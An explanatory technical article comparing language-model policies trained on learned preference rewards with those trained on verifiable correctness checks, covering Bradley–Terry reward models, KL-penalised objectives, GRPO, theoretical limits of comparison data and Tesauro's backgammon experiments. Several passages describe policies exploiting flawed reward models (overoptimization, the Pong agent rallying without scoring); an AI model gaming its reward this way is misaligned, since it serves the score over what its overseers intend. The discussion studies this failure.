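# Measured gaps between preference-trained and ground-truth-trained policies in checkable domains

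## Preference rewards, checked rewards and how the gap is measured

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and reward. The system produces a move or a piece of text and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing outputs a policy. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the scores come mostly from two sources.

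One source of reward is human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two outputs and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give outputs scores that account for these picks, and the policy then trains to score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks, teaching simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips a second or two long. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a pipeline with three stages: the language model imitates good answers, a reward model learns from comparisons, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model to score well on the reward model. The main reason for collecting comparisons is that people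 often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Rewards can also come from checking whether an output is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each output and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, which keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code that must pass tests, formal proofs, factual questions and games that end in a win or a loss among the suitable domains.

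Much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked against a true score, which is why RLHF exists. Without that score, nobody can tell how much a policy lost by learning from comparisons. On a checkable task, a researcher can measure the loss by training one policy without the answer key and another with it, then scoring both against the key. The gap is the difference between the two scores.

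### From comparisons to scores

A comparison carries no number. To get from choices to scores, most of this work relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of output a, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

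Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss to minimize is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

averaged over all pairs. If the model places the winner 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it places the winner 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

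The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this point formally. A reward-model score of 1.2 is therefore not enough to tell whether an answer is good, since the answer may only be the best of several bad ones. A verifier's score of 1 means that the answer passed the check, regardless of how other answers scored.

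### The shared objective

Once there is a score r, from either source, the textbook objective is the same. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers the trained policy gives, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained policy favours answers that were rare at the start. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

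This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Ideal training reweights the starting model's answers by their exponentiated scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, inverts this relationship to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Policies trained with DPO also count as preference-trained.

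Practitioners apply the KL penalty more loosely than textbooks describe. RLHF adopted it largely to keep the policy from exploiting a faulty reward model, which is less of a concern with a verifier. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001, and the verifier-based recipe in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty.

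Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against the reward model, but without further training the policy. It draws n answers, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one. A larger sample is more likely to include answers that the reward model overrates.

### One problem, four answers

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the optimizer used in much of the later work. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. The reward can come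 from a reward model or a verifier.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to one maths problem:

| Answer | Reward-model score | Advantage | Verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full working | 1.2 | +1.09 | 1 | +1 |
| Right, terse | 0.4 | −0.16 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.9 | +0.62 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, garbled | −0.5 | −1.55 | 0 | −1 |

Both sets of rewards average 0.5. Training on the reward model makes the polished wrong answer more likely and the terse right one less likely, and training on the verifier does the reverse.

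The reward model in this example correctly orders three of the four possible pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. If the starting model gives the four answers equal probability, the exact solution with β = 1 raises the share of right answers from 50% to 61%. With the verifier as the reward instead, the share reaches 73%.

Best-of-4, by contrast, shows no loss, because the top-scoring answer happens to be right. For the same reason, the policy would become perfect if β shrank to zero. If the polished wrong answer had scored 1.3, shrinking β to zero would instead have produced only wrong answers. The loss from a given flaw depends on the optimizer and how strongly it is applied.

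Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, illustrate that worse case with a group of six answers. Their learned reward is a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. It scores a wrong answer highest, so an optimizer that ranks answers by this score alone gives that answer the largest possible advantage, +2. Their own method ranks answers by correctness first, uses the learned score only to break ties, and gives the same answer an advantage of −0.4.

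If all four answers are wrong, the verifier scores each one zero, so every answer sits exactly at the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. A reward model still ranks the four, and its ranking may favour better attempts. Liu and colleagues describe this difficulty with RLVR, noting that the reward is less noisy but positive signals may be rare. The gap therefore does not necessarily favour the verifier.

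### Where a gap can come from

Nothing in the table explains why the polished wrong answer outscored the terse right one. There are four candidates.

The raters may have made mistakes, perhaps because the polish persuaded them, they were tired, or different raters wanted different things. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in quality grows, but real people still make mistakes when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed, when fitting their reward model, that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

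A preference comparison records which of two answers a rater thought was better, but not by how much or whether either is correct. When both are correct, the rater chooses based on something else, such as level of detail, and the loss treats that choice the same way as one between a right and a wrong answer. A single score then has to reflect both correctness and these other qualities, so a terse correct answer can score below a polished wrong one even if the raters judged every pair sensibly.

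The reward model may have had too little training data. If its examples include few terse answers, its scores for such answers will be unreliable. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce this error.

Alternatively, training may have led the policy to produce outputs unlike those people compared. A reward model can be accurate on the old outputs and badly wrong on the new ones, and optimization favors outputs that the reward model scores too high. More comparisons of old outputs do not help much. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when comparisons are collected only at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. If the policy drifts far enough, the result is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score still rises while the true score falls.

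Experimenters can partly separate these sources by changing where the comparisons come from. The cleanest choice is a simulated rater, a program that looks up the true reward of both outputs and picks the one with the higher reward. It makes no errors, so any remaining gap comes from the other three sources. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on simulated robots, adds flaws to this rater one at a time. One flawed rater flips 10% of its choices, another weighs the end of a clip more heavily than its start, and others choose noisily, skip pairs or declare ties. Comparing each flawed rater with the flawless one isolates that flaw's effect on the gap.

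Christiano and colleagues tested whether leaving out reward totals matters by fitting the reward network either to the true total reward of each clip or to choices between clips derived from the true reward. On the robot tasks, fitting to choices worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. At least in these experiments, then, using choices instead of totals was not obviously a handicap.

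Human raters introduce all four sources at once. This is the realistic case and the hardest to interpret. If people and a simulated rater answer the same number of queries on the same task, the difference between the results roughly estimates how much human judgment helps or hurts.

A third option in board games is to infer comparisons from experts' moves. An expert who plays one move has, in effect, ranked it above every other legal move in that position. Nobody has to be asked for comparisons, and the errors in them are the expert's own mistakes in play. But the record doesn't rank the rejected moves against each other, and it covers only positions that experts reach. A program that plays differently from experts soon reaches positions outside the record, so the problem of coverage is easy to see with these comparisons.

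However, a learned reward model can be trained on something other than preferences. The one in *DeepSeekMath* learned from labels that a rule assigned by checking answers. Comparing that model with the rule can show how much is lost by using a learned reward instead, but it provides no evidence about human raters.

### What a clean comparison holds fixed

An experiment can show that the reward caused a gap only if it keeps everything else the same. Both runs should start from the same model, train on the same prompts with the same optimizer and budget, and be scored against ground truth. Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions.

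The measured gap between two rewards can change in size and direction with the optimizer. Pronesti and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two rewards and two ways of computing advantages, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. Under the standard GRPO formula, the verifier scored 37.4% and the process reward model 36.4%. Under a variant that uses only the ranks of the rewards, the process reward model scored 37.1% and the verifier 36.0%. When each reward is paired with its usual optimizer, the verifier leads by 37.4% to 37.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of one point is weak evidence that either reward is better.

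The starting model also matters. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a weaker and a stronger starting model reached the same verifier reward in training, but the weaker one moved further in KL divergence and usually did worse on test problems. The final Tulu models also started from checkpoints already trained on preferences with DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This gain measures the benefit of adding a verifier after preference training, not the gap between a preference-trained policy and a verifier-trained one.

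The budget includes training steps, answers sampled per prompt, the number of human comparisons, and how far the policy may move from the reference policy. The same β can constrain two runs differently, because reward-model scores have no natural unit and doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the objective as halving β. GRPO removes most of this problem from the advantages by dividing by the standard deviation. Another remedy is to match the KL divergence that the two runs actually reach. The length of training can also change the result. When Pronesti and colleagues trained on the sum of verifier reward and process score for three times the usual length, the mean process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

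Scoring both policies with the reward model would inflate the score of the policy trained on it. Less obviously, the same is true of a verifier used for both training and scoring, since verifiers also make mistakes.

With S_truth for the true score of the ground-truth-trained policy and S_pref for that of the preference-trained one, there are two common ways to state the gap:

difference = S_truth − S_pref

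normalized ratio = S_pref / S_truth

Lee and colleagues use the ratio, which puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale. It suits agents that start untrained, with scores near zero. It doesn't work where scores can be negative, as in Pong, and it is misleading for language models, which can already do much of the task before either kind of training. For them, a fairer ratio compares gains over the starting score S_0: (S_pref − S_0) / (S_truth − S_0).

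Results from Aggarwal and colleagues show how far apart these measures can be. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with an existing general-purpose reward model and, separately, with a rule-based verifier. They did this on two sets of 3,000 maths problems, one with answers a rule can easily check and one with answers it cannot easily check. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics competitions, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

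| Training problems | Start | Reward model | Verifier | Difference | Plain ratio | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 35.20 | 37.33 | 39.63 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard to check | 35.20 | 35.96 | 35.67 | −0.29 | 1.01 | 1.62 |

On the easily checked problems, preference training delivered about half the improvement that ground-truth training did, as measured by the ratio of gains. The plain ratio of 0.94 makes that gap look very small. On the other problems, both methods gained less than one point, so the ratio of gains, 1.62, is one very small number divided by another. The difference of −0.29 points, read next to the starting score, is a safer measure there and shows that the two methods effectively tied.

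## What theory says is lost when rewards are learned from comparisons

A comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, even if the rater never makes a mistake. To study this loss alone, theorists rule out other sources of a gap by assuming that raters make no errors, answer as many questions as training requires, and compare whatever the policy currently produces.

Suppose a policy can follow one of two strategies, S or T, and meets two kinds of problem equally often.

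| | Score on first kind | Score on second kind | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy S | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy T | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Strategy S wins every comparison on the first kind of problem and strategy T wins every comparison on the second, so each wins half. But T averages 9.5 and S averages 5. If T instead scored 0 on the first kind and S scored 9 on the second, every comparison would have the same winner, but S would average 9.5 and T would average 5. A training method given only the winners has to choose the same way in both cases. If it always picks the same strategy, it scores 5 in one of them. If it picks between the two at random with equal probability, it averages 7.25 in both. A method given the scores gets 9.5 in both.

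This loss occurs only if the policy must treat both kinds of problem alike. If it could tell them apart, comparisons would be enough to teach it to use S on the first kind and T on the second, which would score 10 on both.

### A loss that more comparisons cannot remove

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, turn this kind of example into a general theorem. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed set of m "circuits", or ways of answering, and assume that further training only changes which circuit handles which query. The model maps each query to an internal representation and picks a circuit, possibly at random, based only on that representation. Because there are far more queries than representations or circuits, the model can't send every query to its best circuit. A labeler can compare the outputs of any two circuits on any query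 and is always right.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for every such model and every training algorithm, there are true scores under which the best reachable policy beats the trained one by a factor of order √m. This holds even if all scores lie between 0 and 1 and each query's scores add up to 1 across the circuits.

The proof borrows from voting theory, treating queries as voters and circuits as candidates. It first divides the queries into k groups so evenly mixed that no representation the model could learn separates them well. Each group ranks its own circuit first and the other circuits in a fixed order. The algorithm receives only these rankings, so they determine the trained policy. For any representation, that policy must use at least one of the k favoured circuits with probability 1/k or less. The proof then chooses true scores that make the policy perform poorly. The group that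 favours this rarely used circuit gets a score near 1 from it and near 0 from the rest, while every other group gets about 1/m from any circuit. Within each group, the scores differ slightly where needed to preserve the rankings.

With 100 circuits, 10 groups and a single representation, the trained policy averages at most about 0.019. A policy that always used the neglected circuit would average about 0.109, nearly six times as much.

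This is a worst-case result, which means that some damaging set of scores exists for each algorithm, but ordinary tasks may not resemble it. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning tasks do. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Borda count can pass over a compromise candidate that is rarely anyone's favourite but serves everyone well. In a three-query example from the paper, the circuit with the highest total score is never the best on any single query, and it loses the Borda count by 3 points to 4.

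Backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and revise its work, may be such a compromise. It wastes words on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. But because both answers were always correct, the test excluded cases where backtracking corrects a wrong answer. The result is evidence of a bias against backtracking, but weaker evidence that comparisons over a full mix of right and wrong answers would suppress the behavior.

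Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related impossibility result without assuming anything about circuits. No algorithm that uses only comparisons, however many, can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A's improvement is worth far more. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' theorem, this one does not quantify the loss.

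Both papers recommend collecting some information about magnitude. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that limits the loss to a constant factor and needs a number of scored answers that grows only as the square of log m. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They prove that a reward model fitted to these amounts leads to the best model if the data cover every prompt and pair of answers and money measures value linearly. Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had trained on prices.

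### The exception for right-or-wrong answers

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and that raters record a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong. T then beats S only on problems that T gets right and S gets wrong. Problems that both get right add equally to the two accuracies, so

P(T beats S) − P(S beats T) = accuracy of T − accuracy of S

Suppose two strategies, T and S, each attempt 100 problems. Both solve 50, only T solves 20, only S solves 10, and neither solves 20. T's accuracy is 70% and S's is 60%. T wins 20% of the comparisons and S wins 10%, so T leads by 10 points in both accuracy and win rate. Comparisons lose no information about the size of a win, because every win is worth exactly 1. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues doesn't apply, because its proof needs intermediate scores such as 1/m.

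The result depends on what happens to the 70 ties.

| Treatment of the 70 ties | T wins | S wins | T's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ties | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Decided by coin flip | 55 | 45 | +10 |
| All given to S for its neater style | 20 | 80 | −60 |

The usual reward-model loss requires a winner for every pair, so raters must choose even when both answers are right or both are wrong. Choosing at random adds noise but leaves the average lead unchanged, whereas choosing by style can reverse the result even if raters never prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, though they note that this works only where a coarse standard of success, such as right or wrong, is enough.

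If the comparisons record correctness and ties, their failure to record how much better one answer is cannot explain a gap on mathematics problems with a single right answer. The gap must have another cause, such as raters' errors, too little data or a policy that has drifted away from the answers people compared. For the same reason, a small gap in mathematics is weak evidence that the gap will be small where success comes in degrees, as in a video game with points or a program judged on speed. Chess falls in between because a draw is worth half a point. Turning a loss into a win gains twice as much as turning a draw into a win, but each counts as one comparison won.

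### When comparisons cost little more than rewards

Raters' mistakes can help if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the opening example, S leads by 1 point on the first kind of problem and would win 73% of those comparisons. T leads by 10 points on the second kind and would win practically all of those, and 63% of comparisons overall. The formula also converts each win rate back into a difference in score.

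Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, build a training method on this idea. It wraps around an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies the rewards:

1. The method keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new attempt, the method checks whether those functions roughly agree on how it compares with one fixed baseline attempt. If they do, it returns the agreed value without consulting anyone.
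3. If they disagree, raters compare the attempt with the baseline many times. The method converts the win rate into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

If the algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards, it needs no more attempts at the task than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, and does not grow with the length of training.

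The guarantee requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. It also requires a known formula linking differences in reward to choices, and the formula's curve must never become too flat. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample for each of the last two conditions.

Suppose a safe action always leads to a middling outcome, and a gamble leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. If raters always choose the better outcome, their comparisons fit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middling and worst outcomes, but they fit 1, 0 and −0.5 equally well. The gamble averages −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, while the safe action gets 0 under both, so the comparisons don't determine which action is better.

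In the other, raters do make mistakes. They prefer the best outcome to the middling one 70% of the time, the middling to the worst 80% of the time and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula explains these rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, while a differently shaped curve explains them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is slightly worse than the safe action under the first set of rewards and slightly better under the second. (The published proof has these two chances the wrong way round, which makes the safe action better in both cases.)

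The flatness of the logistic curve matters because when one option nearly always wins, comparisons give little information about the size of its lead. Telling a 99.99% win rate from a 99.999% one takes a very large number of comparisons. The curve's slope is about 0.2 at a lead of 1 and 0.00005 at a lead of 10. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope, so raising the largest lead from 1 to 10 multiplies that number by nearly 20 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a less pessimistic bound is possible.

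Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare comparisons with a single reward at the end of each attempt, which is also what a verifier of final answers provides. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their method with such rewards needs on the order of

C · d · H³ / ε²

attempts. Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible score and d measures the complexity of the functions the method has to learn. C, the coverability, is low when one fixed mix of situations and actions covers everything that the available policies might do. With Bradley–Terry comparisons the order is the same, with a constant that depends on how sharply raters distinguish good attempts from bad.

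Chen and colleagues also construct tasks that are easy to learn with a reward at every step but require a number of attempts exponential in d with only a single reward at the end. The same is true when a verifier checks only final answers, so the difficulty isn't due to using comparisons.

Their guarantee, like that of Wang and colleagues, assumes that the learner's functions can represent the true reward. It also comes from an algorithm that estimates rewards and plans exploration together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can leave the learner stuck where it gathers no useful data, however long it trains. Standard RLHF is closer to this two-step procedure.

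### When real choices do not fit the formula

These positive results depend on raters' errors carrying information about magnitude. Zhao and colleagues doubt that they do, and point out that Bradley–Terry noise is mostly impossible to verify. They also prove that a small change to the formula brings the loss back. If the probability that a beats b is u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)), where u is the true score, choices depend only on the ratio of the scores. Scores of 1 and 0.5 then produce the same win rate, 67%, as scores of 0.01 and 0.005, so an important difference on one query looks the same as a trivial one on another. Under this formula the worst-case loss is of order m.

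Whitfill and Slocum observe that almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and that almost everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore assigns these two improvements about the same value. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a reward model has to estimate the pair's win rate from similar pairs.

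*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that raters may split evenly because they missed the difference between two answers, not because the answers are equally good. If raters were equally inattentive to everything, only the scale of the rewards would change, but if their attention varies between comparisons, there may be no single set of scores that explains their choices. This could happen, for example, when a long proof contains a subtle error.

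People's choices can also form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, which no set of scores can represent. In that case, Wang and colleagues aim for a policy, possibly randomized, that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), when each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model but the data doesn't record who made each choice, choosing a maximal lottery gives essentially the smallest worst-case loss of average satisfaction.

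Researchers disagree about how badly RLHF does with such a mixed population. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) found that RLHF's loss factor can grow exponentially with the sharpness of people's choices. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, use a finer analysis that caps the rewards and call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on the mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model gives before RLHF. The dispute matters less for checkable tasks, where raters may disagree about style but the correct answer is the same for all of them.

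### How the loss grows as the penalty loosens

However a reward model comes to be wrong, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective shows what its errors do to the policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work this out. Let e(x, y) be the learned reward minus the true reward for answer y to prompt x. The ideal policy for the learned reward is then

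π_learned(y|x) = π_true(y|x) · w(x, y), where w(x, y) = exp(e(x, y) / β) / average of exp(e / β)

Here π_true is the ideal policy for the true reward, β is again the coefficient of the KL penalty, and the average runs over answers from π_true. An answer that the reward model overrates becomes more common by a factor exponential in the error divided by β. In compact form, their formula for the gap on a given prompt is

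gap = −Cov(true reward, w)

with the covariance also taken over answers from π_true. An error that is the same for every answer costs nothing, and errors unrelated to quality cost little. The damage comes from overrating bad answers.

The previous section's four answers to a maths problem show the effect of β. The table gives the share of right answers under the exact solution, first with the verifier's rewards and then with the two versions of the reward model. The right answer with full working scores 1.2 in both versions.

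| β | Verifier | Polished wrong answer scores 0.9 | Polished wrong answer scores 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 67% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 77% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 95% | 27% |

In the last column, training first raises accuracy slightly and then lowers it below its starting level of 50%, a small example of overoptimization. In the column before it, the gap widens from 12 points to about 21 and then shrinks to 5, because the answer the reward model scores highest happens to be right. Loosening the penalty therefore doesn't always widen the gap, even though it always magnifies the reward model's errors.

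Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss:

|gap| ≤ K · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the learned reward)

Both quantities are measured on the starting model's answers, and K is at most exp(2B / β) / β if no reward exceeds B in absolute value. A sufficiently accurate reward model therefore guarantees a small loss, but the accuracy required rises exponentially as β falls. The limit can be very loose. For the last column of the table it is about 5 at β = 1, although two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1.

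Comparisons alone may not give that accuracy. Suppose raters compare step-by-step solutions only with each other, and short answers only with each other. Adding any fixed number to the score of every step-by-step solution leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, but it can completely change which type of answer the policy favours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a reason to collect magnitudes. In this case, comparisons between the two types would also help, as long as raters' choices followed the formula.

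Averaging several reward models removes only some of the error. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but any errors they share remain. Models trained on the same comparisons all lack the same information, and averaging them cannot supply it.

These formulas describe a policy that solves the objective exactly. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while GRPO, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older optimizer common in RLHF, fell well short. These tests scored policies with the same reward model that guided them, so they do not show how much true reward was lost. Measuring that loss requires experiments that score policies against correct answers.

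## Expert comparisons and game results in backgammon, Othello and chess

A board game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so the result can serve as a ground-truth reward. Playing two programs against each other measures the gap between them. Records of expert play provide the preference comparisons, since each chosen move can be ranked above its legal alternatives. Researchers trained game programs on both kinds of data long before RLHF.

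In backgammon, a network that learned from the results of its own games beat an identical network that learned from an expert's choices. In Othello, however, the program that learned from experts' choices beat the one that learned from game results. The main chess studies of expert judgments have no matching program trained on results.

### Training a network on an expert's moves

Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. Landing on a lone enemy checker, called a blot, sends it back to the far end of the track. Players can also line up their checkers to block the opponent. With 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, programs of the 1980s and early 1990s couldn't search far ahead. They scored each position with a rule called an evaluation function and played the move that led to the best-scoring position.

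Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, ran the main experiments on how to learn such a function. His 1988 paper, *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, proposed learning it from comparisons. He argued that an expert would take far too long to score every legal move, including all the bad ones, and that experts don't think in absolute scores anyway. Recording which move the expert chose is much easier.

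His network takes two positions that could follow from the same roll and learns to output 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. It has two halves with mirrored weights. Each half reduces one position to a number, and the difference between the two numbers determines the output. Swapping the positions therefore reverses the answer exactly, and the network can never prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. After training, one half serves as the evaluation function. Reward models in RLHF have much the same design.

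The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. In each position, the network learned that his move was better than each alternative. He also trained networks on the same data to score single moves. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the comparison-trained network picked his move 65% of the time and the move-scoring network 58%, even though the first had only about 300 weights and the second had 8,000. A complete program built from comparison-trained networks won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, up from 59%. Against Tesauro himself it won 42%, up from an estimated 35%.

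Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, also learned from 400 games he had played against himself, with his move in each position treated as the best one. In today's terms, it was a preference-trained policy with one rater. Its networks received the locations of the checkers and a few hand-made features describing concepts experts use. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reported that it won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London, which made it the first learning program to win a tournament.

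### Learning from the results of self-play

TD-Gammon, which followed, needed no expert. Its network estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position, and training moves each estimate closer to the one that comes after it. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. This technique is called temporal-difference learning. After step t, the network's weights change by

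Δw = α · (P(t+1) − P(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇P(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here P(t) is the estimate at step t, ∇P(k) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at step k fastest, and α is a small learning rate. The factor λ sets how much of the correction applies to earlier positions. Tesauro set it to 0.7, so the estimate one step back receives 70% of the correction and the estimate two steps back receives 49%. If White's estimated chance falls from 0.60 to 0.50 after a move, the network lowers its estimates for the preceding positions.

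The network chose the moves for both sides. It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game. It had only the rules and the result of each game to learn from.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared the two methods on networks of the same design. The inputs described only how many checkers each side had at each location. One set learned from an expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions, using the 1988 comparison method, and the other learned from self-play. The best self-play network had 40 hidden units (the units between a network's inputs and outputs) and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation.

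| Program | Learned from | Hand-made features | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparison-trained network | Expert's choices | No | 59.4% |
| Best self-play network | Game results | No | 66.2% |
| Neurogammon | Expert's choices | Yes | 65% |
| Larger self-play network | Game results | Yes | 73% |

A human beginner wins about 40% of games against Gammontool, a decent intermediate player 60% and an expert 75%. The networks without hand-made features each played 10,000 test games, enough to measure their win rates to within about one percentage point. In another 10,000 games against each other, the self-play network won 55% and the comparison-trained network 45%. Untrained networks win about 1% of games against Gammontool, so learning from comparisons raised the win rate about 90% as much as learning from results did.

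The self-play network also matched Neurogammon, winning 50% of 10,000 games, even though Neurogammon had the extra features. The last row of the table comes from the shorter conference version of Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. He gave self-play networks Neurogammon's features, and the best of them won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. This comparison is less controlled, because the network had 80 hidden units and more than 25,000 weights, and trained for over 300,000 games.

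The main test favoured the self-play network by hiding its rather poor play in pure races. The comparison-trained networks were trained only on positions in which the two sides could still hit or block each other, so Gammontool's own algorithm took over for both sides once a game became a pure race.

Tesauro also tested the networks on 500 positions by counting how often they picked the expert's move. The comparison-trained networks did better on this test even though they lost more games, so judging the two methods by agreement with the expert would have favored the weaker one.

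### Why game results won in backgammon

The missing information about magnitude, which drives the worst cases in theory, probably explains little of this gap. A program that has to pick a move needs only the right order among the positions it can reach. Tesauro gives an example with two moves:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| First network's estimate | 0.842 | 0.843 |
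| Second network's estimate | 0.719 | 0.621 |

A network with very accurate position estimates can still pick the wrong move, while one whose estimates are far off can pick the right one. Tesauro's self-play backgammon networks resembled the second kind. Their estimates were typically wrong by about 10 percentage points, while the best move and its rivals often differed by 1 point or less. They still chose well because the positions reachable from one roll are similar, and the networks misjudged them all by about the same amount.

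The expert's mistakes are a more likely cause. Tesauro ran the same comparison on the last phase of the game, when all the checkers are home and only have to be removed. Good play there is easy, and a table of exact probabilities gives the best move. Small self-play networks did worse than networks trained on about 1,700 of his choices, but larger self-play networks caught up. In races across the whole board, the self-play networks came close to the comparison-trained ones, even though the test measured agreement with Tesauro's choices. The self-play networks did better only in the full game, where hitting and blocking make positions hard for a person to judge.

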